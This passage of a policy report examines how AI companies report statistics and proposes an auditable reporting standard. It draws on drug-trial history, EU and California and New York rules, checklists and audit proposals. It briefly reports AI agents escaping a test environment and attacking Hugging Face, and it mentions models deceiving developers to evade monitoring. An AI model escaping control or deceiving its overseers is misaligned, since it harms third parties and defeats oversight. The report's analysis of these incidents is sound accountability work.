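Full trials are harder to copy, because AI models change within weeks or months. VIGOR took 22 months from the first enrolment to publication. In APPROVe, the difference between Vioxx and placebo became significant only after 18 months of treatment. Few AI models stay in use unchanged for that long. A drug also stays the same from trial to pharmacy, whereas OpenAI made GPT-4o much more flattering with a single update. Anyone reporting a result for an AI system therefore has to specify the version and the dates.

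Short experiments can be repeated for each new model, but they miss harms that develop slowly. If a year of daily conversations makes some people more isolated, a two-week test of each new version won't detect it. Researchers could instead follow the same users for a year while the model changes. This would measure the effect of the whole service rather than any one version.

AI also has no equivalent of the FDA's files. Turner could count the missing trials because drug companies must give the FDA their results before they can sell a drug. AI companies have no general duty to give a regulator the results of every test before they release a model. They publish most of their statistics on their own websites, so journal editors can't make registration a condition of publication. A voluntary registry would probably start with few entries, as ClinicalTrials.gov did.

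The registry would also need a limited scope, because an AI company may run thousands of small internal tests while it develops a model, and a list of them all would be useless to most readers. The company could register only the tests whose results it might later announce. If it then registered ten and published one, readers would at least know that the other nine existed, whereas doctors did not know about the unpublished trials of vilazodone.

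Many AI figures, such as the share of Google's code written by AI, don't come from trials. Neither does the number of reports that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children receives. The closest medical parallel to such reports is the system for reporting suspected side effects once a drug is on sale, which can reveal a new danger but can't show how common it is. For figures that don't come from trials, preregistration would mean fixing the definition in advance. If Google published its formula now and used it for the next announcement, readers could tell whether AI's share had risen or the measurement had changed.

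Blinding is also harder with AI tools. Patients in VIGOR took a dummy version of the drug they weren't assigned, so nobody could tell the two groups apart. A programmer can see whether an AI tool is writing the code, and may work differently or estimate the time less accurately as a result.

An AI company that has kept an old model can run it today on the same tasks as the new one, with the same tools and judges. This gives it one advantage over a drug company, which cannot treat past patients again under today's conditions.

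## What AI reporting rules and checklists already require

The European Union and California now require some AI companies to report on the risks of their most powerful models, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Researchers have also written checklists for reporting AI tests. Most of these rules and checklists concern model tests and extreme risks, so they would have changed few of the figures companies publish about code, working hours or users in distress.

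### Europe's model reports

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk". A model normally counts as posing systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) uses the same threshold to define advanced models. The Act describes the duties in general terms, and a code of practice from the European Commission (2025) fills in the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Meta chose not to sign it in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that they do.

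Companies that sign must send a model report to the Commission's AI Office before they put such a model on the European market. The report covers how the company assessed the model's risks and the results of its tests, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The examples help officials understand what a score measures, but five are too few to check the score. If the company graded one answer in ten wrongly, there would still be a 59 percent chance (0.9^5) that all five examples were graded correctly.

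The code also requires companies to use at least state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's abilities, and to match the resources that someone misusing the model might have. This is because a model can look harmless if its testers give it few attempts or poor tools. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' published practices with this rule.

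The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also requires independent outsiders to test the model, unless the company shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because companies have to publish only a summary of the model report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

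### California's ban on misleading statements

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. With each new model, those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

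SB 53 has no rules on how to present those results. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* gives the example "Model poses low risk to critical infrastructure per our evaluation", which a company could write without giving the number of tests or a comparison. The paper finds that such summaries typically have vague methods and rely on internal testers. SB 53 requires a company to disclose the role of outside testers but not to hire any.

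SB 53 also prohibits any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how the developer manages that risk. The ban could apply to a blog post or an interview as well as an official report. Suppose a company announces that its model failed 95 percent of tests in which it had to plan a major cyberattack, but omits that the model had only one attempt at each and that its safety filters were on. That could be misleading under the law. SB 53 doesn't cover exaggerated claims about how much time a model saves programmers.

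The definition of catastrophic risk covers only a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. OpenAI's estimate of users with signs of suicidal planning falls outside the ban because a million separate conversations are not a single incident. Even a misleading claim about catastrophic risk is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

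Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. It also reported that OpenAI disputed the accusation and that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

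### Eighty incidents, 27 of them public

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after hundreds of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the public knew of at most about a third of the incidents. The two counts don't show how often OpenAI loses control of an agent. Calculating that would require the number of tests it ran and a definition of "lost control".

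SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report most of these incidents. Under the law, a loss of control is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. A company could therefore lose control of its agents dozens of times without causing death or injury and correctly report no critical safety incidents.

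From 2027, California's emergency services office must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The law doesn't require the report to include how many models were in use or how heavily people used them, so a rise in incidents won't by itself show that models have become more dangerous.

California sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are cited on the cover of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards. Unfair competition law covers business claims of all kinds, but the state seeks only $2,500 per violation. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, who replied that the lawsuit appeared to single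 the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

### New York's RAISE Act

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The governor had objected that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity". The amendments replaced much of its text with California's, and the final version covers the same models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

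Davis Polk explains that, from January, developers will have to file disclosures, publish documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

New York differs from California in who enforces the law. The amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A financial regulator is used to asking companies how they calculated a number. The department might be able to require denominators and baselines for the disclosures the act covers without a new law.

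### Checklists for numbers

Checklists cover numbers in much more detail than these laws do, but they are voluntary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 questions about how a company reports tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. One is "Does the report state the number of evaluation items?" Others concern who graded the answers, how often the graders agreed, and whether the company decided in advance which result would count as dangerous.

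STREAM also includes questions about human baselines, such as "Does the report describe how human performance was elicited?" A separate checklist for such baselines, published by Wei and colleagues in 2025, covers how researchers chose the people and whether those people took the same test as the model. A company that used either checklist would have to disclose the kind of time limits and restrictions that made some comparisons between people and AI hard to interpret.

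CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the medical checklist CONSORT, adds 14 items for trials in which patients' care depends partly on an AI system. One is "State which version of the AI algorithm was used". Another requires researchers to report any analysis of the system's errors or explain why they did none. Medical journals can require authors to follow CONSORT-AI.

The instruments differ in which of the five requirements they cover:

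| Requirement | EU code | SB 53 and RAISE | STREAM | CONSORT-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Partly, through details of each test | No | Yes | Yes |
| Baseline | No common rule | No | Yes, or a reason for its absence | Yes |
| Provenance | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Stable category | No common rule | No | Partly: changes to a standard test | Yes: researchers must declare changes |
| Independent severity rating | Partly, through outside evaluators | No | No | No, but researchers must say who assessed the outcomes |

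Like CONSORT, STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a company can run a bad test and still meet every item. The company can also grade the results itself, as long as it says so.

### How well company reports do

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three researchers, who had also helped write STREAM, sent their grades to the companies for comment before publishing them.

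They found that 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met by one report or another. (Some of STREAM's 28 questions are alternatives, so no single test has to answer them all.) This makes the reports look better than any of them was, because a criterion counts if one company met it for one test. The results for individual tests were lower:

| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3, a test on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
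| o3, long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4, best result on any test | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best result on any test | 5 of 19 (26%) |

Some of the missing details would have changed how a reader saw the results. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59 percent on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. It had used an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's developers ran the version they recommend, in which the model must find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35, an improvement that the easier version had not shown. OpenAI did state which version it used, but the developers published their recommendation only after OpenAI's report.

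Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favours Gemini. Readers of Google's report could have learned that the new model was better than the old ones, but not that it was at or above expert level.

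None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. All of them lacked sample questions, full details of how testers prompted the model, and a clear statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic, for example, gave results for a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but showed none of the questions. Companies have good reason to keep such questions secret, but STREAM lets them black out the dangerous parts or have an independent body confirm details they can't publish.

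These results are more than a year old, and the companies wrote the reports before STREAM existed. The results show which details companies chose to include without the checklist, not how well companies follow it. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time.

CONSORT-AI has a longer record. In 2022 Plana and colleagues reviewed 41 randomised trials of machine learning in health care and found that none met every item on the checklist. In 38 of them, the researchers had not analysed the system's errors. Many of the trials probably started before the checklist came out, so this too is weak evidence about whether it improves reporting.

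A newer project, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), measures how complete the published results are across many language models. It draws on a shared collection of test results, so it can't include a test that nobody has added. It also doesn't assess whether a score is good enough for a model to be safe.

### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about building their models, the models themselves, and how people use them. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers found that companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release.

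The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, which the researchers described as a decline in transparency. They had also changed the questions and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so some of the fall could come from harder questions or from newcomers with low scores. To measure the change in transparency, the researchers would need to score the same companies on the same questions in both years.

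The finding about impact doesn't depend on that comparison. It also fits the figures that OpenAI, Google and others have published, most of which describe a model's effects and didn't appear in a formal report on the model.

### Figures outside the rules

| Figure | Where it appeared | Do SB 53 or the EU code require the missing context? |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws found by Claude | Dashboard and announcements | No |
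| Google's share of AI-written code | Investor calls and announcements | No |
| Minutes saved by ChatGPT | Report for businesses | No |
| Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits | Research post and system card | Partly |
| ChatGPT users in distress | Company announcement | Probably not |
| Amazon's reports of abuse material | Reports to NCMEC | No |
| Accuracy of medical summaries and AI detectors | Advertising | No, but consumer law applied |

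Mythos Preview's Firefox result is the closest to what the rules cover, because a model that can write exploits could help cause a catastrophic cyberattack. Anthropic gave the number of attempts in the system card but not next to the result in its research post. Companies may be more careful in documents that regulators read, but a rule that applies only to those documents won't help someone who reads only the post.

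The figure for users in distress is a less clear case. Under the EU code, companies must report serious incidents, which can include serious harm to a person's mental health. But these reports describe what happened to particular people, so even a complete set wouldn't show what share of users was in distress. The code's safety chapter also applies to models rather than the products built with them, and ChatGPT's age checks, parental alerts and break reminders are part of the product.

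### The case for leaving them alone

One argument against regulating these figures is that companies might stop publishing them. A participant in a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the law's ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, since a court might find what they say misleading. The same could happen with impact figures. No law made OpenAI estimate how many users show signs of suicidal planning, and it might not have done so if an incomplete estimate could lead to a fine.

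This is a serious objection to large penalties for honest mistakes. It is a weaker objection to requiring companies to state the denominator and the definition, because a company already needs both to calculate a percentage. A company with no baseline could say so. Regulators could also protect estimates made in good faith, as SB 53 does. Some companies would still withhold figures, particularly those that make them look bad, so a rule that applied only to published numbers would need to be easy to meet.

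Companies also argue that disclosure can violate their right to free speech or reveal trade secrets. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires companies to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

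That concern applies less to most of the facts missing from this report's cases. A competitor would learn little about how to build Claude from how many flaws Anthropic's partners had confirmed. Other details, such as the computing power used for each scan, could be commercially sensitive. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets from their published documents if they explain the reason as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. The same approach could work for statistics.

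The time and money needed to comply depend on what a rule requires. In sample answers written for STREAM, a few sentences were enough for many of the items. Running a proper control group can take months and cost far more, so a small company might reasonably publish a figure without one. SB 53 and RAISE already apply their heaviest duties only to large developers.

President Trump made a broader argument about innovation in a December 2025 executive order. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", so that companies don't face 50 conflicting sets of rules. Conflicting definitions would be a nuisance for a company that publishes one figure for the whole country. But New York avoided much of that problem by adopting California's text, and a single national rule on statistics would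 avoid it too.

A badly chosen rule could also lock in a poor measure. *Evaluation Cards* acknowledges this risk for its own format, which reflects choices about what counts as a complete evaluation. If a regulator had told every company in 2024 to report the share of characters written by AI, companies might still be publishing that number now that agents write whole programs. Requiring each company to publish its formula, and to recalculate the previous figure whenever the formula changes, would let measures improve while keeping new figures comparable with earlier ones.

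## A reporting standard that an auditor could check

The table below compares one published figure from each of the seven cases with the five requirements. "Stated" means the company gave the information alongside the figure. "In a note" means it appeared in a footnote, a separate document or the body of a long report.

| Figure | Denominator | Baseline | Provenance | Stable category | Independent severity rating |
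|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source flaws found by Claude | Stated | Absent | Stated | In a note | Stated |
| Google's share of AI-written code | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Not needed |
| Minutes saved by ChatGPT | In a note | Absent | Stated | Absent | Not needed |
| Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits | In a note | Stated | Stated | In a note | Not needed |
| ChatGPT users in distress | Stated | Absent | In a note | Stated | Absent |
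| Amazon's reports of abuse material | In a note | Absent | In a note | Absent | Absent |
| Pieces' rate of severe errors | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Of the seven figures, only the Firefox result came with a baseline. Google published earlier figures for AI-written code, but they are a usable baseline only if the definition has stayed the same. Denominators are missing less often, since five of the seven figures have one somewhere. The marks for Pieces are based on its advertising, and the company may have told hospitals more.

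Companies could fix the entries marked "in a note" by moving a sentence. The absent entries vary much more in how much effort they would take to fix. Google must have a formula for its percentages and could publish it today, but OpenAI would have to run a new study to learn whether its users are in more distress than other people.

### Eight items and eight tests

The standard proposed here has eight items, based on the faults in the seven cases and on checklists such as CONSORT and STREAM. Those checklists cover what a company should write down, and this standard adds a record that an auditor can request and a test that the company can fail. No organisation has adopted the standard.

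| What the company publishes | Record the auditor inspects | Test that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Numerator and denominator, with dates | The database query and its saved output | Rerun the query. It fails if the totals differ, or if the numerator includes items that aren't in the denominator. |
| 2. A flow count from first detection to final outcome | A log with the status and date of every item | Add up the stages. It fails if items disappear between them. |
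| 3. The baseline and the reason for choosing it | Results of every comparison the company ran | Recalculate with the other baselines. It fails if the company left out a relevant and less flattering one. |
| 4. Who or what produced each count | Logs that name the person, model or tool | Trace 100 random items to their source. It fails if the source isn't the published one. |
| 5. A numbered version of the definition, with old and new series overlapping after a change | The dated text of every version | Recalculate one past period under both versions. It fails if the results don't match the published overlap. |
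| 6. Severity ratings by a named independent rater, with agreement rates | Each rater's individual grades | Have a second panel re-rate a random sample. It fails if the panel upholds clearly fewer ratings than the company claims. |
| 7. The uncertainty of the figure | Error calculations, and error rates for any automatic classifier | Have people classify a random sample by hand. It fails if their estimate is clearly outside the published range. |
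| 8. All planned measures, including unfavourable ones | A plan dated before data collection | Compare the plan with the announcement. It fails if a measure is missing without explanation. |

A company that reports a percentage should list what it excluded from the denominator. For its first Economic Index, Anthropic sampled about a million conversations and kept only those about work, as Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported, so it is wrong to quote percentages from that sample as shares of all Claude use. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use excluded people under 18, banned accounts and users who had opted out of training, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*. If OpenAI's estimate of users in distress has the same exclusions, it leaves out minors.

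A figure can surprise people even when its denominator is correct. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, but that 78 percent of the labour force worked at a firm that had. The figures come from different surveys, and a firm with 5,000 employees counts once in the first and 5,000 times in the second.

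Some published figures might already fail the second test. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children's breakdown of reports for 2025 leaves about 70,000 unexplained, and Anthropic's ledger of software flaws lists far fewer fixes than its dashboard does. An auditor with the full log could look up the missing items one by one to find out whether either gap reflects a mistake.

The overlap in the fifth item lets readers join two series. Suppose a company says AI wrote 50 percent of its code in March. It then changes its definition and announces 60 percent for September, which looks like a rise of a fifth. If it also reports that March was 40 percent under the new definition, readers can see that AI's share rose by half. Without an overlap, an honest report would stop the comparison at the break. Allen does this with Census Bureau data on AI adoption, giving the growth rate only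 up to September 2025 because the survey's method changed later that year.

A company could complete all eight items and still mislead people. The Vioxx trial could have met every item on a reporting checklist while using the wrong comparison drug, and an AI company could likewise choose a useless baseline and explain its choice at length. An auditor therefore needs the freedom to reject a baseline that doesn't suit the claim and to add a test the company didn't expect, rather than only checking that each item is complete.

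The cost for a small firm depends mostly on the third, sixth and seventh items. The others use records that a company already needs to calculate its figure. A firm that can't afford a comparison group could write "no baseline", much as STREAM allows, but it would have to drop any claim that its product is better than something else.

### Re-rating a random sample

The sixth test requires the most expert work. Anthropic's May projection assumed that 62.4 percent of the 4,450 unreviewed flaws Claude had rated high or critical would hold up, which an auditor could test. For a margin of error of 5 points either way, with 95 percent confidence, the auditor needs a random sample of

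1.96² × 0.624 × 0.376 ÷ 0.05² = 361

This formula assumes an unlimited supply of findings. A standard correction for a supply of 4,450 lowers the number:

361 ÷ (1 + 360 ÷ 4,450) = 334

The claim fails if the panel upholds less than 57.4 percent of the sample, which is 5 points below the claimed share. The chance of failing depends on the true share among all 4,450:

| True share that is high or critical | Chance that the claim fails |
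|---|---|
| 62.4%, as claimed | 2% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 55% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99% |

The test would almost certainly detect a claim that was 12 points too high but would usually miss one that was 2 points too high. That seems good enough, because a true share of 60 percent would barely change Anthropic's projection of nearly 3,900 serious flaws, while a true share of 50 percent would lower it to about 3,300.

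The panel shouldn't see Claude's rating. The auditor could also mix in some findings that maintainers have already rejected, to check that the panel doesn't approve everything. Reviewing the 334 findings would take 12 days at the outside firms' combined pace of about 27 a day. Little of that work would be wasted, because the panel's verdicts could go into reports to maintainers. But reviewing findings in random order could delay some urgent reports.

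Smaller companies have to re-rate a larger fraction of their findings, because the required sample doesn't shrink in proportion to the total. A company with 100 findings and the same claimed share would have to re-rate 79 of them for a margin of 5 points, or 48 for a margin of 10. It could reasonably choose the wider margin if it publishes that margin.

### Rewriting "more than ten thousand"

In the same May announcement, Anthropic wrote that its partners had found "more than ten thousand" high or critical vulnerabilities. In the proposed form, with blanks that only Anthropic and its partners can fill, the claim would read:

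> Between [start date] and [end date], [number] of about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview to search [number] programs. The searches produced [number] separate findings, [including or excluding] those from Anthropic's own scans. [Claude, the partners or an outside firm] rated more than 10,000 of them high or critical on [scale and version]. People checked [number] of these, chosen [at random or in order of severity]. They confirmed [number] as real and [number] as high or critical, which suggests a total of [low estimate] to [high estimate]. Two raters who graded the same findings agreed [share] of the time. By [date], partners had fixed [number]. [Older tool] found [number] on the same programs with the same budget [or "We made no comparison with an older tool"]. We chose these measures on [date] and also planned to report [measures, with results].

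A headline could shorten this to "Partners' AI searches flag more than 10,000 serious flaws, [number] confirmed by people", which keeps the most important blank. If the partners had confirmed all 10,000, the new wording would make Anthropic's claim stronger.

Anthropic withheld details of partners' findings to protect users, but an attacker could not use these totals to work out where to look. A breakdown by partner might help an attacker identify a company with hundreds of unrepaired flaws. Anthropic could show that breakdown to an auditor and publish only the totals.

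### Who could do the auditing

An accounting firm could rerun a database query, but re-rating software flaws takes security researchers, and judging conversations about suicide takes clinicians. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new profession for such work. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes auditing AI companies, and some co-authors work for organisations that could win business from the proposal, such as the safety-testing company UL Solutions.

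Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outside verification of a leading developer's safety and security claims, along with an evaluation of its systems and practices, based on deep access to non-public information. Auditors might examine a model's internals, training records and minutes of decisions, and interview staff. The paper describes four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and at level 2 the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word. At level 4 the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say that levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

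Most of the eight tests need less access than that. To check OpenAI's figure for minutes saved, an auditor needs the survey questions, the answers and the calculation, but does not need to look inside a model. The proposal focuses on safety, so commercial figures like this one are mostly outside its scope. The figures on Firefox exploits and users in distress fit the proposal better, because its list of risks includes cyberattacks and facilitating self-harm.

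To protect trade secrets, the paper suggests that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The public would get a shortened report, and the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full one. Companies already share secrets this way with financial auditors and with firms they hire to test their security. The public would have to trust the auditor about anything the shortened report left out, so that report should at least list which of the eight tests the auditor ran and which the company failed.

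That trust is harder to justify if the company pays the auditor and can hire a more lenient one next year. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for lenient auditors, and an oversight body modelled on the one for auditors of listed American companies. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One possibility is for AI companies to pay into a common fund, from which an independent body hires and assigns the auditors, so that no single company could reward an auditor for a favourable result.

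Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. An audited error rate for OpenAI's distress detector, for example, would lapse when OpenAI changed the detector.

### What a hash can prove

An auditor needs to know that a company hasn't edited its earlier records. The hashes on Anthropic's ledger of software flaws help with this. Changing one character of a finding's text produces a completely different hash, so Anthropic specifies the format down to the order of the fields and the absence of spaces. Hashes also stay on the ledger after Anthropic withdraws a finding, so the company can't remove its failures from the record.

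A hash can't be used to detect later changes to a flaw's grade if an outside firm hadn't yet graded the flaw when Anthropic computed the hash. Hashes also can't prove that a ledger is complete, because a company might never have entered some findings. Someone outside the company has to keep a dated copy of the list to prove when an entry was made. Otherwise the company could replace a record and its hash together.

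Companies could use the same method for the eighth item. Before collecting data, a company would publish a hash of its definition, baseline and planned measures, then reveal the text with the results. Competitors would learn nothing in the meantime. But a company could publish hashes of ten plans and later reveal only the one that suited its results, so the auditor would have to see the text behind every hash, including those for studies the company abandoned.

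### Outsiders inside the company's data

Many of the tests require access to private conversations. CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) reported that AI companies gave outsiders no information about how people used their products. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a limited form of access that the company later tried. METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford each wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the questions for every conversation, and the researchers received only totals and summaries. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude, but it couldn't stop them from publishing unfavourable findings.

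The pilot suggests that privacy is a weak reason to withhold totals. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and couldn't identify anyone, although they did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

The pilot would fall short as an audit, though, because Anthropic chose groups it already knew, paid for the analysis and had the final say on what data to share. The pilot also excluded business customers, so nobody could use it to check a claim about how companies use Claude.

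Anthropic also redacted or removed some results before sharing them, mainly descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. For the Stanford group's study, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), these results covered 4.28 percent of conversations. Even a redaction this small could make a published figure for rare misuse almost meaningless, though it matters less for common behaviour. If Anthropic had removed all those conversations and half of the rest showed some behaviour, the true share would be between 47.9 and 52.1 percent. If only 0.15 percent of the rest showed it, the true share would be between 0.14 and 4.4 percent.

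Nobody could compare Claude's answers with the conversations, which is the most serious weakness for an auditor. Anthropic warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if researchers ask what went wrong and don't let it answer "nothing". The researchers first tested their questions on public conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude users' conversations.

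An auditor could write several hundred test conversations, half of them harmless, and count the classifier's errors. This would show whether the question given to Claude forces it to find fault, and it wouldn't require anyone's private messages. But invented conversations may be easier or harder to classify than real ones. In an experiment in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), AI models played users asking an assistant for help with 100 maths problems. The assistant's success rate ranged from 9.6 to 26.8 percent, depending on which collection of real conversations the simulated users had learned from. For the final check, clinicians or other experts would still have to read some real conversations, either on the company's premises or with the users' consent.

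### Data from outside the companies

Researchers can also collect conversations without the companies' help. The AI Observatory, a project led by Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, formerly of MIT, combines seven collections of conversations that people had agreed to share. Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* reports that the combined data covers 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 AI models from 2023 to 2025. Reuel says "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' own reports.

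The Observatory can show what kinds of use companies leave out of their reports, but it is too small to check the rate of a rare event. If 0.15 percent of its users showed signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT in a typical week, that would be 7 or 8 people, give or take 5. The conversations also span three years, so only a fraction of the users would have been active in any one week. And people in a crisis may be less willing than others to share their conversations.

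Public collections also differ from one another. *Dataset Signatures* applied the Observatory's categories to three of them and found that people looked for information in 34 percent of conversations in one and 58 percent in another. A combined figure therefore depends on how many conversations come from each collection. One widely used collection, WildChat, comes from free chatbots on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so its users are probably more technical than most, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out. That paper adds that such data is still worth using because recent reports by AI companies don't mention erotic content.

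Outside data work better for checking common behaviour. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, examines conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use accounts for 55 to 64 percent of them, and coursework is about as common as work. If those three categories cover nearly everything, 78 to 82 percent of the conversations were not for work. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own study put the share of non-work messages at more than 70 percent. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the first covers conversations in four countries and the second covers messages worldwide, but the comparison gives no sign that OpenAI's figure is badly wrong.

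Larger panels could test claims about rarer events. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from the year to June 2026, and its published figures include 65,689 American adults. If all of them used ChatGPT in the same week, a rate of 0.15 percent would mean about 99 people, give or take 20, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 0.3 percent. But the participants volunteered, so the result would describe them and not ChatGPT's users in general.

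Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* has a different kind of selection problem. It includes the chat histories of 5,000 Americans going back to December 2022, all of whom still used ChatGPT in 2026. People who tried it in 2023 and stopped using it are missing, so the data could make early users look more loyal or enthusiastic than they were.

Outsiders can also check the number of users. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses web traffic to count unique visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites. Such a count could expose a greatly exaggerated user total, but it would miss people who use only a phone app.

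In *We Need Google Trends for AI*, Marsh (2026) suggests that companies could fill some of these gaps with a public tool like Google Trends, which shows how interest in search terms changes. Marsh argues that testers can find a harmful answer but can't tell how much it matters without knowing how many people ask the question. Google Trends wouldn't provide that number, because it shows relative interest on a scale from 0 to 100. A version for AI would also need to publish the underlying totals, perhaps rounded to protect privacy.
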